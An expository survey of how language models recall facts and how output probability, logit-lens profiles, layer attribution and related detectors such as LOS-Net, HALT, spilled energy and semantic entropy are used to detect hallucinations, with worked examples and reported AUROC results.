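# Output Probability, Logit-Lens Profiles and Layer Attribution as Hallucination Detectors in Language Models

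## How a model recalls a fact and where the recall can fail

A language model generates text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text can be fluent but false. Researchers call a statement a hallucination if it is false or lacks support in the source the model was working from. Some researchers try to detect hallucinations from measurements taken inside the model as it answers: the probability of the words it produces, how the answer develops across the layers, and how much each layer contributes to it.

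*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) illustrates a typical error with the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The correct continuation is "Honolulu", but a model may continue with "Chicago", a city that often appears near Obama's name in its training text. The sentence reads equally well with either city, so any sign of the error before someone checks the fact must be in the computation that led to the word.

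### From tokens to an answer

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that usually runs into the thousands. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block gathers information from the vectors at earlier positions in the text. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on one position at a time. Neither block replaces the vector; each computes an update and adds it. The running total at a token position is the residual stream. With $a_l$ for the attention output of layer $l$ and $m_l$ for its MLP output,

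$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

and over all $L$ layers

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector with which the token entered. GPT-2 XL, an early open-weight model with 48 layers, thus ends with a sum of 97 vectors: the starting vector and 96 updates. The sum is exact, but its terms are not independent, because every block computes its update from what earlier blocks have already added.

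To get from $h_L$ to a word, the model rescales the vector (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the output matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score, or logit, for every token, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$z = W\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L), \qquad p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Output probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "Chicago" exceeds that of "Honolulu" by 1 and every other token is negligible, "Chicago" receives a probability of about 0.73. This is true whether no layer added anything in favour of "Honolulu" or the earlier layers strongly favoured it and the last few reversed this. Very different layer contributions can add up to the same output, which is the basic reason for looking at the layers as well as the final probability.

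### The three-step account of recall

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give the most widely used account of how a fact gets from a model's weights into its answer. They studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which contain a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (ownership) and call for an attribute (Apple) as the next token. They ran about 1,200 prompts each on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and kept only those the model completed correctly.

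In the early layers, MLP blocks add information about many of the subject's attributes to the vector at its last token, whichever attribute the prompt is about. Geva and colleagues applied the output matrix to this vector partway through the network and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Setting the early MLP updates to zero over ten consecutive layers cut that share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

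Attention then carries information to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. Only attention moves information between positions, so Geva and colleagues tested this step by blocking it. When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject tokens over a window of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the answer dropped by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this drop came from blocking earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation before it receives the subject's attributes.

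The model must then select one attribute. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update to the last position had the eventual answer as its top token. That answer ranked only around 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention does more than copy the top-ranked candidate. Cheang and colleagues describe this process by depth, with early layers enriching the subject, middle-layer attention carrying its attributes to the last token, and upper layers turning the result into a word. This description separates carrying attributes from selecting one, but in the original experiments attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block) often did both at once.

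This account doesn't apply to every prompt or model. Nearly a third of the GPT-2 prompts showed no such extraction by attention, and the study tested only two older models on prompts they answered correctly. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of experiment on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models fitted the pattern, but in Qwen-based models the earliest attention blocks contributed more to recall than the MLP blocks did. Recall can also take a further route when a question includes an extra condition, such as a year. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports that the year affects the answer partly through the subject's vector and partly by a direct path to the last position.

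Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined the enrichment step more closely in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In their running example, they pass the vector for "Angela Merkel" through only a few chosen layers, fill the layers in between with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, and test whether the model still gives "German" as Merkel's mother tongue. For most facts, the smallest set of layers that preserved the answer contained several layers with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one backup set, which was longer and deeper in the network. There is therefore no single layer where one could check whether a given fact is missing. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn more generally, drawing on earlier work, that a network's computation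 does not divide neatly into layers and attention heads, even though these are convenient units for analysis.

### Where recall can fail

Even with these qualifications, the three steps suggest where the Chicago error could arise. The model may store nothing useful about the subject, in which case enrichment adds little. It may store the birthplace, but attention may never bring it to the last token. Or several attributes may reach the last token, and the wrong one may get the highest logit. When the weights hold the right fact but the model fails to bring it to the position where the answer appears, the failure is a retrieval error, which is unrelated to document retrieval.

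Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, tried to count such failures, using about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank queries. They projected the MLP updates at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary and checked whether the right answer reached the top 1% of tokens at any layer. If it never did, they classed the error as a failure of enrichment, and otherwise as a failure of extraction. Enrichment failures made up 22.1% of errors for Llama-2, 30.2% for Pythia and 67.3% for GPT-J, all models of six to seven billion parameters. The 1% cutoff is a convention, and the extraction class doesn't separate cases where the attribute never reached the final position from cases where it did but another candidate outranked it. A low rank also doesn't prove that the weights lack the fact.

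*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests behaviourally whether a model that fails to recall a fact has still encoded it. For example, a model may be unable to say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet supply the name when shown the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model usually completes such a passage correctly or usually answers a question placed at the end of it. They count it as known only if the model usually answers all four questions about it correctly without the passage, two asking from subject to object and two in reverse. Of 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% but could not recall between a quarter and a third without intermediate reasoning. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts neither encoded nor known fell from 85% at one billion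 parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The method infers storage from answers, without examining the model's internals. A long passage may also help a model guess, which Calderon and colleagues tried to limit by choosing facts that are hard to guess from context.

Models still fail to store some facts, however. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that recall of scholarly references improves along an S-shaped curve with model size and with how often a topic occurs in the training data. At the bottom of the curve, models fill in a template with invented details. The curve explains only about 60% of the variation across 16 models, but the contrast with Wikipedia facts is plausible. Developers are likely to give an encyclopaedia priority in training, while an obscure paper may leave hardly any trace.

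A wrong attribute can win through a different mechanism. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that Pythia-2.8b produces its answers by adding several partial contributions. Some attention heads extract a subject's attributes regardless of the question, so given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still raises the logit of "basketball". Other heads raise the logits of many countries at once, whoever the subject is. The right answer usually wins because both kinds of heads raise its logit. This would make "Chicago" a natural mistake, since it is both a city and strongly associated with Obama. Cheang and colleagues call such errors associated hallucinations. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) describes a similar contest when a model demonstrably knows the fact, in which the correct token gradually weakens relative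 to the false one before the final decoding stage.

The account above covers short factual questions whose answer is the next token or two. A model that reasons at length first writes intermediate tokens, each of which requires a new pass through all the layers, so a fact can reach the answer through text the model has already written. Calderon and colleagues found that this reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning-optimised models had encoded but could not recall directly. There is no reason to expect a long derivation to follow the same steps at the same depths. Chughtai and colleagues also caution that their attribution to individual source tokens may mislead in longer contexts.

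### Two meanings of confabulation

Many researchers call one kind of hallucination confabulation, but they disagree on which kind. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulations as arbitrary and incorrect generations. A post of the same title (2024) by OATML, the Oxford group behind that work, gives the practical test, which is whether the answer changes when the same question is asked again with a different random seed. *Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, 2025) uses the term for invented facts about entities the model does not know. In its example, Llama 3 fluently listed headaches, facial pain and numbness as early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", a condition that does not exist.

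The two definitions classify some errors differently and both miss others. If a model named the same invented symptoms in every sample, it would be confabulating by Ardoin and colleagues' definition but not by Farquhar and colleagues'. If a model answered "Chicago" every time, the error would fit neither definition, because the answer is consistent and Obama is a known entity. Farquhar acknowledged in a University of Oxford news release (2024) that his method does not catch consistent mistakes. Defining confabulation by its instability would also favour detectors that measure instability. A broader definition therefore works better for comparing detectors, one that counts any fluent, false answer given where the model should have recalled a fact or declined to answer.

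### What the signals read, and how to score them

Output probability is the probability that the final layer assigns to the tokens the model produced. A logit-lens profile shows how the scores of candidate answers change across layers, computed by applying the final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at every layer. Layer attribution estimates how much each layer or block contributed to the output.

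Any such signal can serve as a detector if it gives each answer a score for how suspect it is. The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a model gives three wrong answers with probabilities 0.30, 0.45 and 0.90 and two right answers with probabilities 0.80 and 0.95, and the detector treats low probability as suspect. Of the six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the detector orders five correctly. It fails on the pair where the wrong answer has probability 0.90 and the right answer has 0.80. Its AUROC, the fraction of pairs it orders correctly, is 5/6, or about 0.83.

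AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so a high value can hide a group of errors that the detector can't detect. For example, suppose a detector scores 0.9 on four fifths of a model's errors and 0.5, which is chance level, on the remaining fifth. If both groups are measured against the same right answers, the overall AUROC is still 0.82. The mix of errors in a test set can therefore affect the AUROC as much as the choice of detector does.

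## Output probability as a sign of error

Output probability requires the least extra computation of these signals, because a model already computes it for every token it generates. An answer usually has several tokens, so a detector must combine their probabilities into one score.

### How to score an answer

Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the tokens of the answer. The probability of each token depends on the prompt and on the answer tokens before it, written $y_{<t}$. The usual summary is the mean log-probability:

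$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The mean log-probability of the tokens is at most 0, which it reaches when the model gives every token a probability of 1. Raising $e$ to this mean gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Perplexity, another common measure, is one divided by that geometric mean.

A detector can instead use the minimum token probability, since one doubtful token may be enough to make an answer wrong:

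$$\min_{t}\; p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Token entropy takes in all the tokens the model could have chosen at a position:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

Suppose a model writes a three-token answer with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98. The natural logarithms are about -0.051, -0.105 and -0.020, so the mean log-probability is about -0.059 and the geometric mean is about 0.94. The minimum probability is 0.90. These values are the same whether the answer is true or false, because the formulas use only the token probabilities.

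Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*, use a simple example to show that the chosen token's probability doesn't reveal how the remaining probability is distributed. If the chosen token has probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms) when the other half belongs to a single alternative, and 2.65 when it is spread over fifty alternatives at 0.01 each. But higher entropy need not mean a greater risk of error. The single alternative could be a different answer, such as "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu", while the fifty could all be harmless ways to begin the same sentence.

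### Wording, length and filler

A token's probability measures how likely the model is to produce that exact wording at that point in the text. A model that has retrieved Obama's birthplace correctly may still divide its probability between "Honolulu", "Hawaii" and "the city of Honolulu". The lower probability of each wording then reflects uncertainty about phrasing rather than about the fact.

Length distorts the score too. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so twenty tokens at 0.95 each give only 0.36. The mean log-probability removes this penalty, but predictable filler words can then hide a low-probability answer. If a ten-token sentence has nine tokens at 0.99 and the name that answers the question at 0.40, the geometric mean is still 0.90. The minimum token probability would be 0.40 here, but in another sentence the lowest-probability token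 might be an opening word that had many good alternatives.

It therefore helps to score only the tokens that carry the answer. Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, tested this on nine benchmarks with two versions each of LLaMA-3 and Mistral. Scoring only the answer tokens raised average AUROC by about 9% when the score was the chosen token's raw logit, and by about 24% for their own measure, described below. Without this restriction, their measure gave false alarms on punctuation and on the first words of sentences. The method requires finding the answer tokens first, which Minut and colleagues did for open-ended questions with a separate seven-billion-parameter model.

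Even the plain mean log-probability of a short answer gives some information about whether the answer is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) compared it with counts of how often the words of the question and answer occur in the training text, using RedPajama-INCITE, an open model family whose training text is public. Mean log-probability was the best single predictor of a wrong answer. On test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, where guessing would give 50%, a single cutoff classified 76% correctly on TriviaQA, 70% on CoQA and 64% on NQ-Open, though the NQ-Open figure varied widely between runs. Zhang and colleagues counted any answer that didn't exactly match a reference as a hallucination, so some of the "errors" may have been correct paraphrases.

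### Why a calibrated model can be confidently wrong

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with probability 0.9 should be right. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found language models fairly well calibrated on question answering.

Calibration describes groups of answers, though, and a detector has to judge each answer individually. If a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with probability 0.95, about 50 of the answers will be wrong, and a detector can't tell them from the 950 right ones by probability because they all have the same one. Good calibration on average can also hide poor calibration on some types of question. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with probability 0.9 and gets 95% right on 800 easy questions but only 70% on 200 hard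 ones. It gets 900 right in total, so it looks perfectly calibrated, but it is badly overconfident on the hard questions.

Unlike calibration, AUROC depends only on how the probabilities rank correct answers against wrong ones. A model that gives every answer a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. Halving all of a well-calibrated model's probabilities would make them too low but leave its AUROC unchanged.

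Training can also lead to confident errors. A base model (one without further training to follow instructions) learns to predict how its training text continues. If most texts repeat a misconception, giving it a high probability may be an accurate prediction of the text, even though the statement is false.

Further training can change this relationship. Minut and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning leads to overconfidence, noting that the average AUROC of the raw logit in LLaMA-3 fell from 0.57 to 0.55 after tuning. This is weak evidence because the change is small, AUROC doesn't measure calibration, and Mistral's score rose from 0.50 to 0.63 in the same experiments.

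### A late adjustment to confidence

Output probability also depends on a correction that some models make in their last layer. Stolfo and colleagues studied neurons (the units inside an MLP block) in the last layer of several open models. A few, called entropy neurons, have large output weights but hardly change any logit directly, because they write along directions that the output matrix $W$ maps almost to zero. In GPT-2 Small, whose vectors have 768 dimensions, roughly a dozen directions have this property.

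These neurons act through the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Call that size $\sigma$, and let a neuron add a vector $u$ for which $Wu \approx 0$. If the size becomes $\sigma'$ and we leave out the normalisation's constant terms, the new logits are

$$z' \approx W\,\frac{h_L + u}{\sigma'} \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,z$$

so every logit shrinks by the same factor. Suppose "Chicago" leads "Honolulu" by 2 and no other token matters, which gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.88. If the neuron doubles the size of the vector, the lead falls to 1 and the probability to 0.73. "Chicago" is still the top answer, but the model is less confident in it.

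To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured how the model's predictions changed over 25,600 tokens of web text. They did this once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it held constant. For randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, holding the scale constant made no significant difference. For the six entropy neurons they examined, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

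The adjustment can be strong on repeated text. When a 100-token passage appeared twice in a row, GPT-2 Small predicted the second copy with much more confidence. Stolfo and colleagues capped one entropy neuron at its average level from the first copy, and the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70% because the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly worsened correct predictions but reduced the penalty for confident errors.

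Stolfo and colleagues also described token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These neurons move the output towards or away from the token frequencies in the training text, which the model tends to fall back on when it is uncertain. One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This suggests the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

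Two answers with equally strong recall can therefore have different output probabilities. An entropy neuron doesn't change the order of candidates for one question, but its rescaling can change how a detector ranks answers to different questions. Stolfo and colleagues measured prediction quality on general text, not how often the adjustment makes a false answer easier or harder to detect.

### Detectors that use more of the output

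A single average discards most of the final layer's output, but several recent detectors use more of it. Bar-Shalom and colleagues built LOS-Net, a small transformer with about one million parameters. At each position, it receives up to 1,000 of the highest next-token probabilities, along with the probability and rank of the token the language model chose. It learns from answers labeled right or wrong.

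LOS-Net was tested on the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with three datasets: HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts, asked without the source passages), IMDB (judging whether a film review is positive) and Movies (questions about film roles). The table gives AUROC for LOS-Net and for untrained and trained baselines. The untrained baselines are simple summaries of probabilities or logits, or the result of asking the model whether its answer is true. The trained baseline is a classifier that learns from labels but uses only the chosen tokens' probabilities and ranks.

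| Model and dataset | Best untrained score | Trained on chosen tokens only | LOS-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Mistral, IMDB | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Mistral, Movies | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3, HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3, IMDB | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3, Movies | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The large gains on IMDB come mostly from training on labels, and IMDB doesn't test factual recall. On the two factual datasets, LOS-Net improves on the best untrained score by 2 to 10 points, and using the full distribution accounts for a good part of that gain. LOS-Net sorts the probabilities by size, which discards the tokens' identities, so it can detect a second token with high probability but can't tell whether that token belongs to a rival answer or a paraphrase.

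LOS-Net did not beat the simple probability scores when applied to a new model or dataset without further training. After less than a minute of fine-tuning on the new setting, it beat them in 15 of 18 transfers between models and 15 of 18 between datasets. Users would therefore still need some labelled answers from their own setting.

*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) keeps fewer alternatives, the top 20 log-probabilities at each position, and treats them as a time series to capture how confidence changes over a response. It trains a recurrent network of five million parameters, which processes the series in both directions, on about 60,000 labelled responses. The main measure is macro-F1, which averages a detector's performance on hallucinated and faithful responses, so a detector that always gives the same verdict scores poorly. On a benchmark spanning ten kinds of task, HALT scored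 0.67 with log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.34 for perplexity and 0.33 for average entropy.

That gap makes perplexity look less informative than it is. Shapiro and colleagues applied one cutoff to all ten tasks, and on some tasks this put nearly every response in the same class when they used the simple scores. On RAGTruth, a set of responses based on source documents, perplexity had a macro-F1 of only 0.26 but an AUROC of 0.63, compared with an AUROC of 0.71 for HALT. Perplexity could rank the responses to some extent, but the shared cutoff was in the wrong place.

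The order of the values seems to matter. Shapiro and colleagues' best classifier trained on summary statistics reached 0.43, while the recurrent network reached 0.59 with only one log-probability per position. Response length doesn't explain the result, since length alone had an AUROC of 0.56 on the benchmark, compared with 0.72 for HALT. A text classifier trained on the same responses scored 0.62, which means that much of the benchmark can also be solved from the wording.

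Most of these tests used responses from other sources, which Shapiro and colleagues ran through Llama to obtain log-probabilities. These measure how unlikely each response is under Llama, which is useful for checking text from elsewhere, but detecting Llama's own errors is a different task. On text that Llama generated, HALT's AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD (questions about a passage), 0.65 on CoQA, 0.65 on HotpotQA and 0.59 on XSUM (summaries). HALT also needs separate training for each model. The Llama version's macro-F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.54 on Qwen's log-probabilities, where weighted random guessing gives 0.51.

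Spilled energy requires no training. Minut and colleagues compare two quantities from neighbouring generation steps. Let $z_t(v)$ be the raw logit of token $v$ at step $t$. Up to a sign convention, the spilled energy of the chosen token $y_t$ is

$$\Delta_t = z_t(y_t) - \log\sum_{v} e^{z_{t+1}(v)}$$

Minut and colleagues treat a gap between two values as a sign of error. The first value is the chosen token's logit. The second combines all the logits at the next step, after the model has added that token to the text. In the theory of energy-based models, which assign every sequence a single score, both values describe the same sequence and should be equal.

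Ordinary training does not enforce this equality. Adding the same constant to every logit at one step leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes the spilled energy. Spilled energy therefore reflects the overall level of the logits, which can't be recovered from the output probabilities. A gap doesn't mean that the model's probabilities contradict each other, so the case for using spilled energy to detect errors has to rest on experiments.

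The results are good on average but uneven. Across the nine benchmarks, spilled energy had a mean AUROC of 0.73 on instruction-tuned LLaMA-3 and 0.77 on instruction-tuned Mistral, compared with 0.55 and 0.63 for the chosen token's raw logit. On TriviaQA with LLaMA-3, it scored 0.87. On Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning about pronouns, it scored between 0.48 and 0.55 for all four LLaMA-3 and Mistral models. It also separated correct from incorrect sums of 13-digit numbers, even when the error was 10 or less, but the researchers had inserted those errors themselves. A model may assign a lower probability to an altered digit than to a mistake it generates itself.

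The method is also not entirely label-free. When an answer has several tokens, the user must choose how to combine their values, and Minut and colleagues used labelled benchmarks to find that taking the minimum worked best. This choice can matter a great deal. For a related measure that uses only the sum over all logits at a single step, taking the minimum gave an AUROC of 0.98 on one version of HotpotQA and 0.14 on IMDB with the same LLaMA-3 model. A score of 0.14 means the ranking was informative but backwards, and a user without labels would not know to reverse it.

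### Comparing the meaning of several answers

All the scores so far come from one response. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. Suppose ten samples contain "Honolulu" four times, "Honolulu, Hawaii" three times and "Chicago" three times. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.09. Grouping by meaning leaves two answers with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, which lowers the entropy to 0.61 and leaves only the disagreement about the city.

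Sampling makes detection much slower. According to Bar-Shalom and colleagues, an earlier version of the method needs ten generations per check. One generation took Mistral-7B about two seconds on their hardware, while a pass through LOS-Net took about a hundred-thousandth of a second. The extra time doesn't guarantee better detection. In scores that Shapiro and colleagues collected from another study, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on CoQA, well above HALT, but only 0.55 on SQuAD and 0.47 on XSUM.

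The method still misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Semantic Energy* that part of the problem comes from using probabilities, which lose information present in the raw logits. They still group answers by meaning but score the groups from logits, and they report better detection across several benchmarks.

### Which errors it can reveal and what access it needs

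Output probability is most useful when the model splits probability between alternatives. If "Chicago" has a probability of 0.45 and "Honolulu" 0.40, the low maximum, the entropy and repeated sampling can all reveal the uncertainty. Such a split can occur when the model has stored little about the subject, or when several attributes reach the final position with similar strength. If "Chicago" has a probability of 0.95, the same measures suggest a low risk of error, regardless of what happened in earlier layers.

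Users who run an open-weight model can obtain every logit, but users of a commercial service depend on what the provider returns. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main programming interface, lists an option that returns the log-probability of each output token and those of the top alternatives. These values are enough to calculate the mean, the minimum and an approximate entropy. Shapiro and colleagues found that the top 20 tokens held 95% to 99.7% of the probability in twelve models. HALT also uses this kind of input. Spilled energy can't be calculated from these values, because a log-probability is a logit minus a sum over all logits at the same step, and the raw logit can't be recovered from the difference.

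The option doesn't work equally well for every OpenAI model. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* on the company's developer forum, a user says that log-probabilities aren't available for reasoning output, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return an empty list when the answer has to follow a fixed data format. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports that a request for 20 alternatives worked on GPT-5.4 but not on GPT-5.4-mini. The behaviour may have changed since these reports. OpenAI states that reasoning can be switched off in GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If log-probabilities still require reasoning to be off, they are unavailable for Astra, the company's flagship model.

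Log-probabilities for the final answer could mislead even when a reasoning model returns them. If the model has already written "Chicago" in its reasoning, repeating the word is an easy prediction, much like the second copy of a passage in Stolfo and colleagues' experiments. A high probability may then mean only that the answer matches the reasoning. Any uncertainty would have shown up as lower probabilities on earlier tokens, which the user can't see.

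## Retrieval errors that output confidence misses

If a model wrongly answers "Chicago" with a probability of 0.95, its output confidence is misleading. Comparing output probabilities with the correctness of the answers is enough to show that models make such errors. But it takes evidence from inside the network to show where an error began, for example in the middle layers, where attention carries a subject's attributes to the position of the answer.

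### Confident errors about facts the model knows

A confident mistake can only be a retrieval error if the model has the right fact. To check this, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, first collected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model consistently answered correctly, both with greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token) and with random sampling. They then asked the same questions after a new introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a general-knowledge test, and Bob, the weaker student, has to answer. They kept the questions that the model now got wrong with greedy decoding.

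They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the runner-up, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that put the fewest answers on the wrong side:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \big[\#\{\text{wrong answers with certainty} > t\} + \#\{\text{right answers with certainty} < t\}\big]$$

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers lay above the cutoff.

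The range, which reaches 40%, is a miss rate. Any imperfect detector leaves some errors on the wrong side of its cutoff, and those errors need not have probabilities near 1. For Mistral-7B with the child's introduction, the cutoff was a probability of only 0.5, and about 20% of the errors exceeded it. The instruction-tuned version of the same model gives stronger evidence of confident errors, since about 20% of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. The errors of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 had probabilities similar to those of the nine-billion version, or slightly higher.

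These confident errors recur on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues compared the questions that produced them under the two introductions. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions in either set appeared in both, compared with less than 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. The comparison doesn't explain why some questions repeatedly produce confident errors.

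*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, sorts errors by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and how certain it is. It tests the knowledge label with steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to push it towards factual answers. Steering can't supply a fact missing from the weights, so it should help only when the model has the fact. In the tests, it reduced errors by up to 22% on questions the model had shown it could answer, and by less than 8% on questions the model had consistently failed. This gap supports the label, though the failed questions may also be harder in other ways. *HACK* reports a frequency of 9% to 43% for highly certain errors, which probably means their share of the errors made despite knowledge. Some methods for reducing hallucinations worked well on average but did disproportionately badly on these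 errors.

Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the errors in these experiments, but something other than failed recall could. Bob is a weak student who only needs to pass, so the model may favour a wrong answer because it predicts that Bob would write one. In that case, it could have retrieved the right fact and still favoured a false one. This objection applies less to the child's introduction, where the model is the one giving help.

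### When the confidence scale misleads

The overlap between right and wrong answers is clear in a much smaller model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused 147. For example, when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards, it confidently named someone other than the winner, Rod Steiger.

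The mean log-probability per token was about -0.10 for correct answers and -0.15 for incorrect ones, or geometric mean probabilities of 0.90 and 0.86. The two distributions mostly overlapped. The five most confident false answers had a geometric mean probability of about 0.95.

Refusals also had high probabilities, because they use predictable wording such as "I don't have information about that." A detector that treats high probability as a sign of truth would group them with correct answers. Anyone evaluating such a detector has to decide beforehand whether a refusal counts as an error. All 147 refusals were responses to questions about events after the model's training cutoff, where the year in the question is a clue that the answer may not be in its training data.

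*Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2027) tested diffusion and autoregressive language models on 400 school-level maths problems with letters swapped to imitate typing errors. A diffusion model starts with a row of hidden positions and fills in the highest-confidence ones first, while an autoregressive model, like those in the earlier examples, writes from left to right. LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model, made 232 errors, all with a confidence of at least 0.9. The autoregressive LLaMA-3-8B made 274 errors, 34% of them with confidence that high.

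The results for all four models on the problems with swapped letters show that such counts depend heavily on the scale of the confidence scores.

| Model | Type | Errors with confidence above 0.95 | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 99.2% | 0.58 |
| DREAM 7B | Diffusion | 18.0% | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Autoregressive | 2.2% | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Autoregressive | 8.9% | 0.61 |

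DREAM made far fewer errors with confidence above 0.95 than LLaDA, but its confidence separated wrong answers from right ones no better. LLaDA's average confidence was 0.983 on errors and 0.986 on correct answers, so nearly all its answers were above 0.95. When Yadav and colleagues rescaled LLaDA's probabilities, the share of errors above 0.95 fell from 99.2% to 0.4%, but the AUROC stayed the same.

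The remaining difference in ranking is small. LLaMA-3's lead over LLaDA could be due to chance, although its lead over DREAM was too large for chance to explain. The experiment also used arithmetic problems with damaged wording, where a model may misread the question or miscalculate, so it gives no direct evidence about failed recall of facts.

### An early attempt to locate the errors

Yu and colleagues address the second claim by looking for the blocks responsible for false answers. They took their queries from ParaRel, a collection of facts stored as subject, relation and object, such as Paris, capital city and France. They kept only relations with a single correct object and treated the model's most probable capitalised token as its answer.

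The split between enrichment and extraction failures described earlier depends on whether the correct object ever reached the top 1% of tokens. Most failures were extraction failures in Llama-2 and Pythia, but not in GPT-J.

They then ran a causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a given part of a system. For a query $u$ with true object $o$ and false answer $o'$, they measured how strongly the model favoured the false answer:

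$$y = \log\frac{p(o' \mid u)}{p(o \mid u)}$$

If "Chicago" has a probability of 0.6 and "Honolulu" 0.2, $y$ is about 1.1. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens and kept the cases in which the true object became more probable than the false one. They then swapped one block's output between the original and noisy runs and recorded how much $y$ changed.

For enrichment failures, the largest effects came from lower-layer MLP blocks at the subject's position. For extraction failures, they came from upper-layer attention at the last position before the answer. These results agree with the three-step account of recall.

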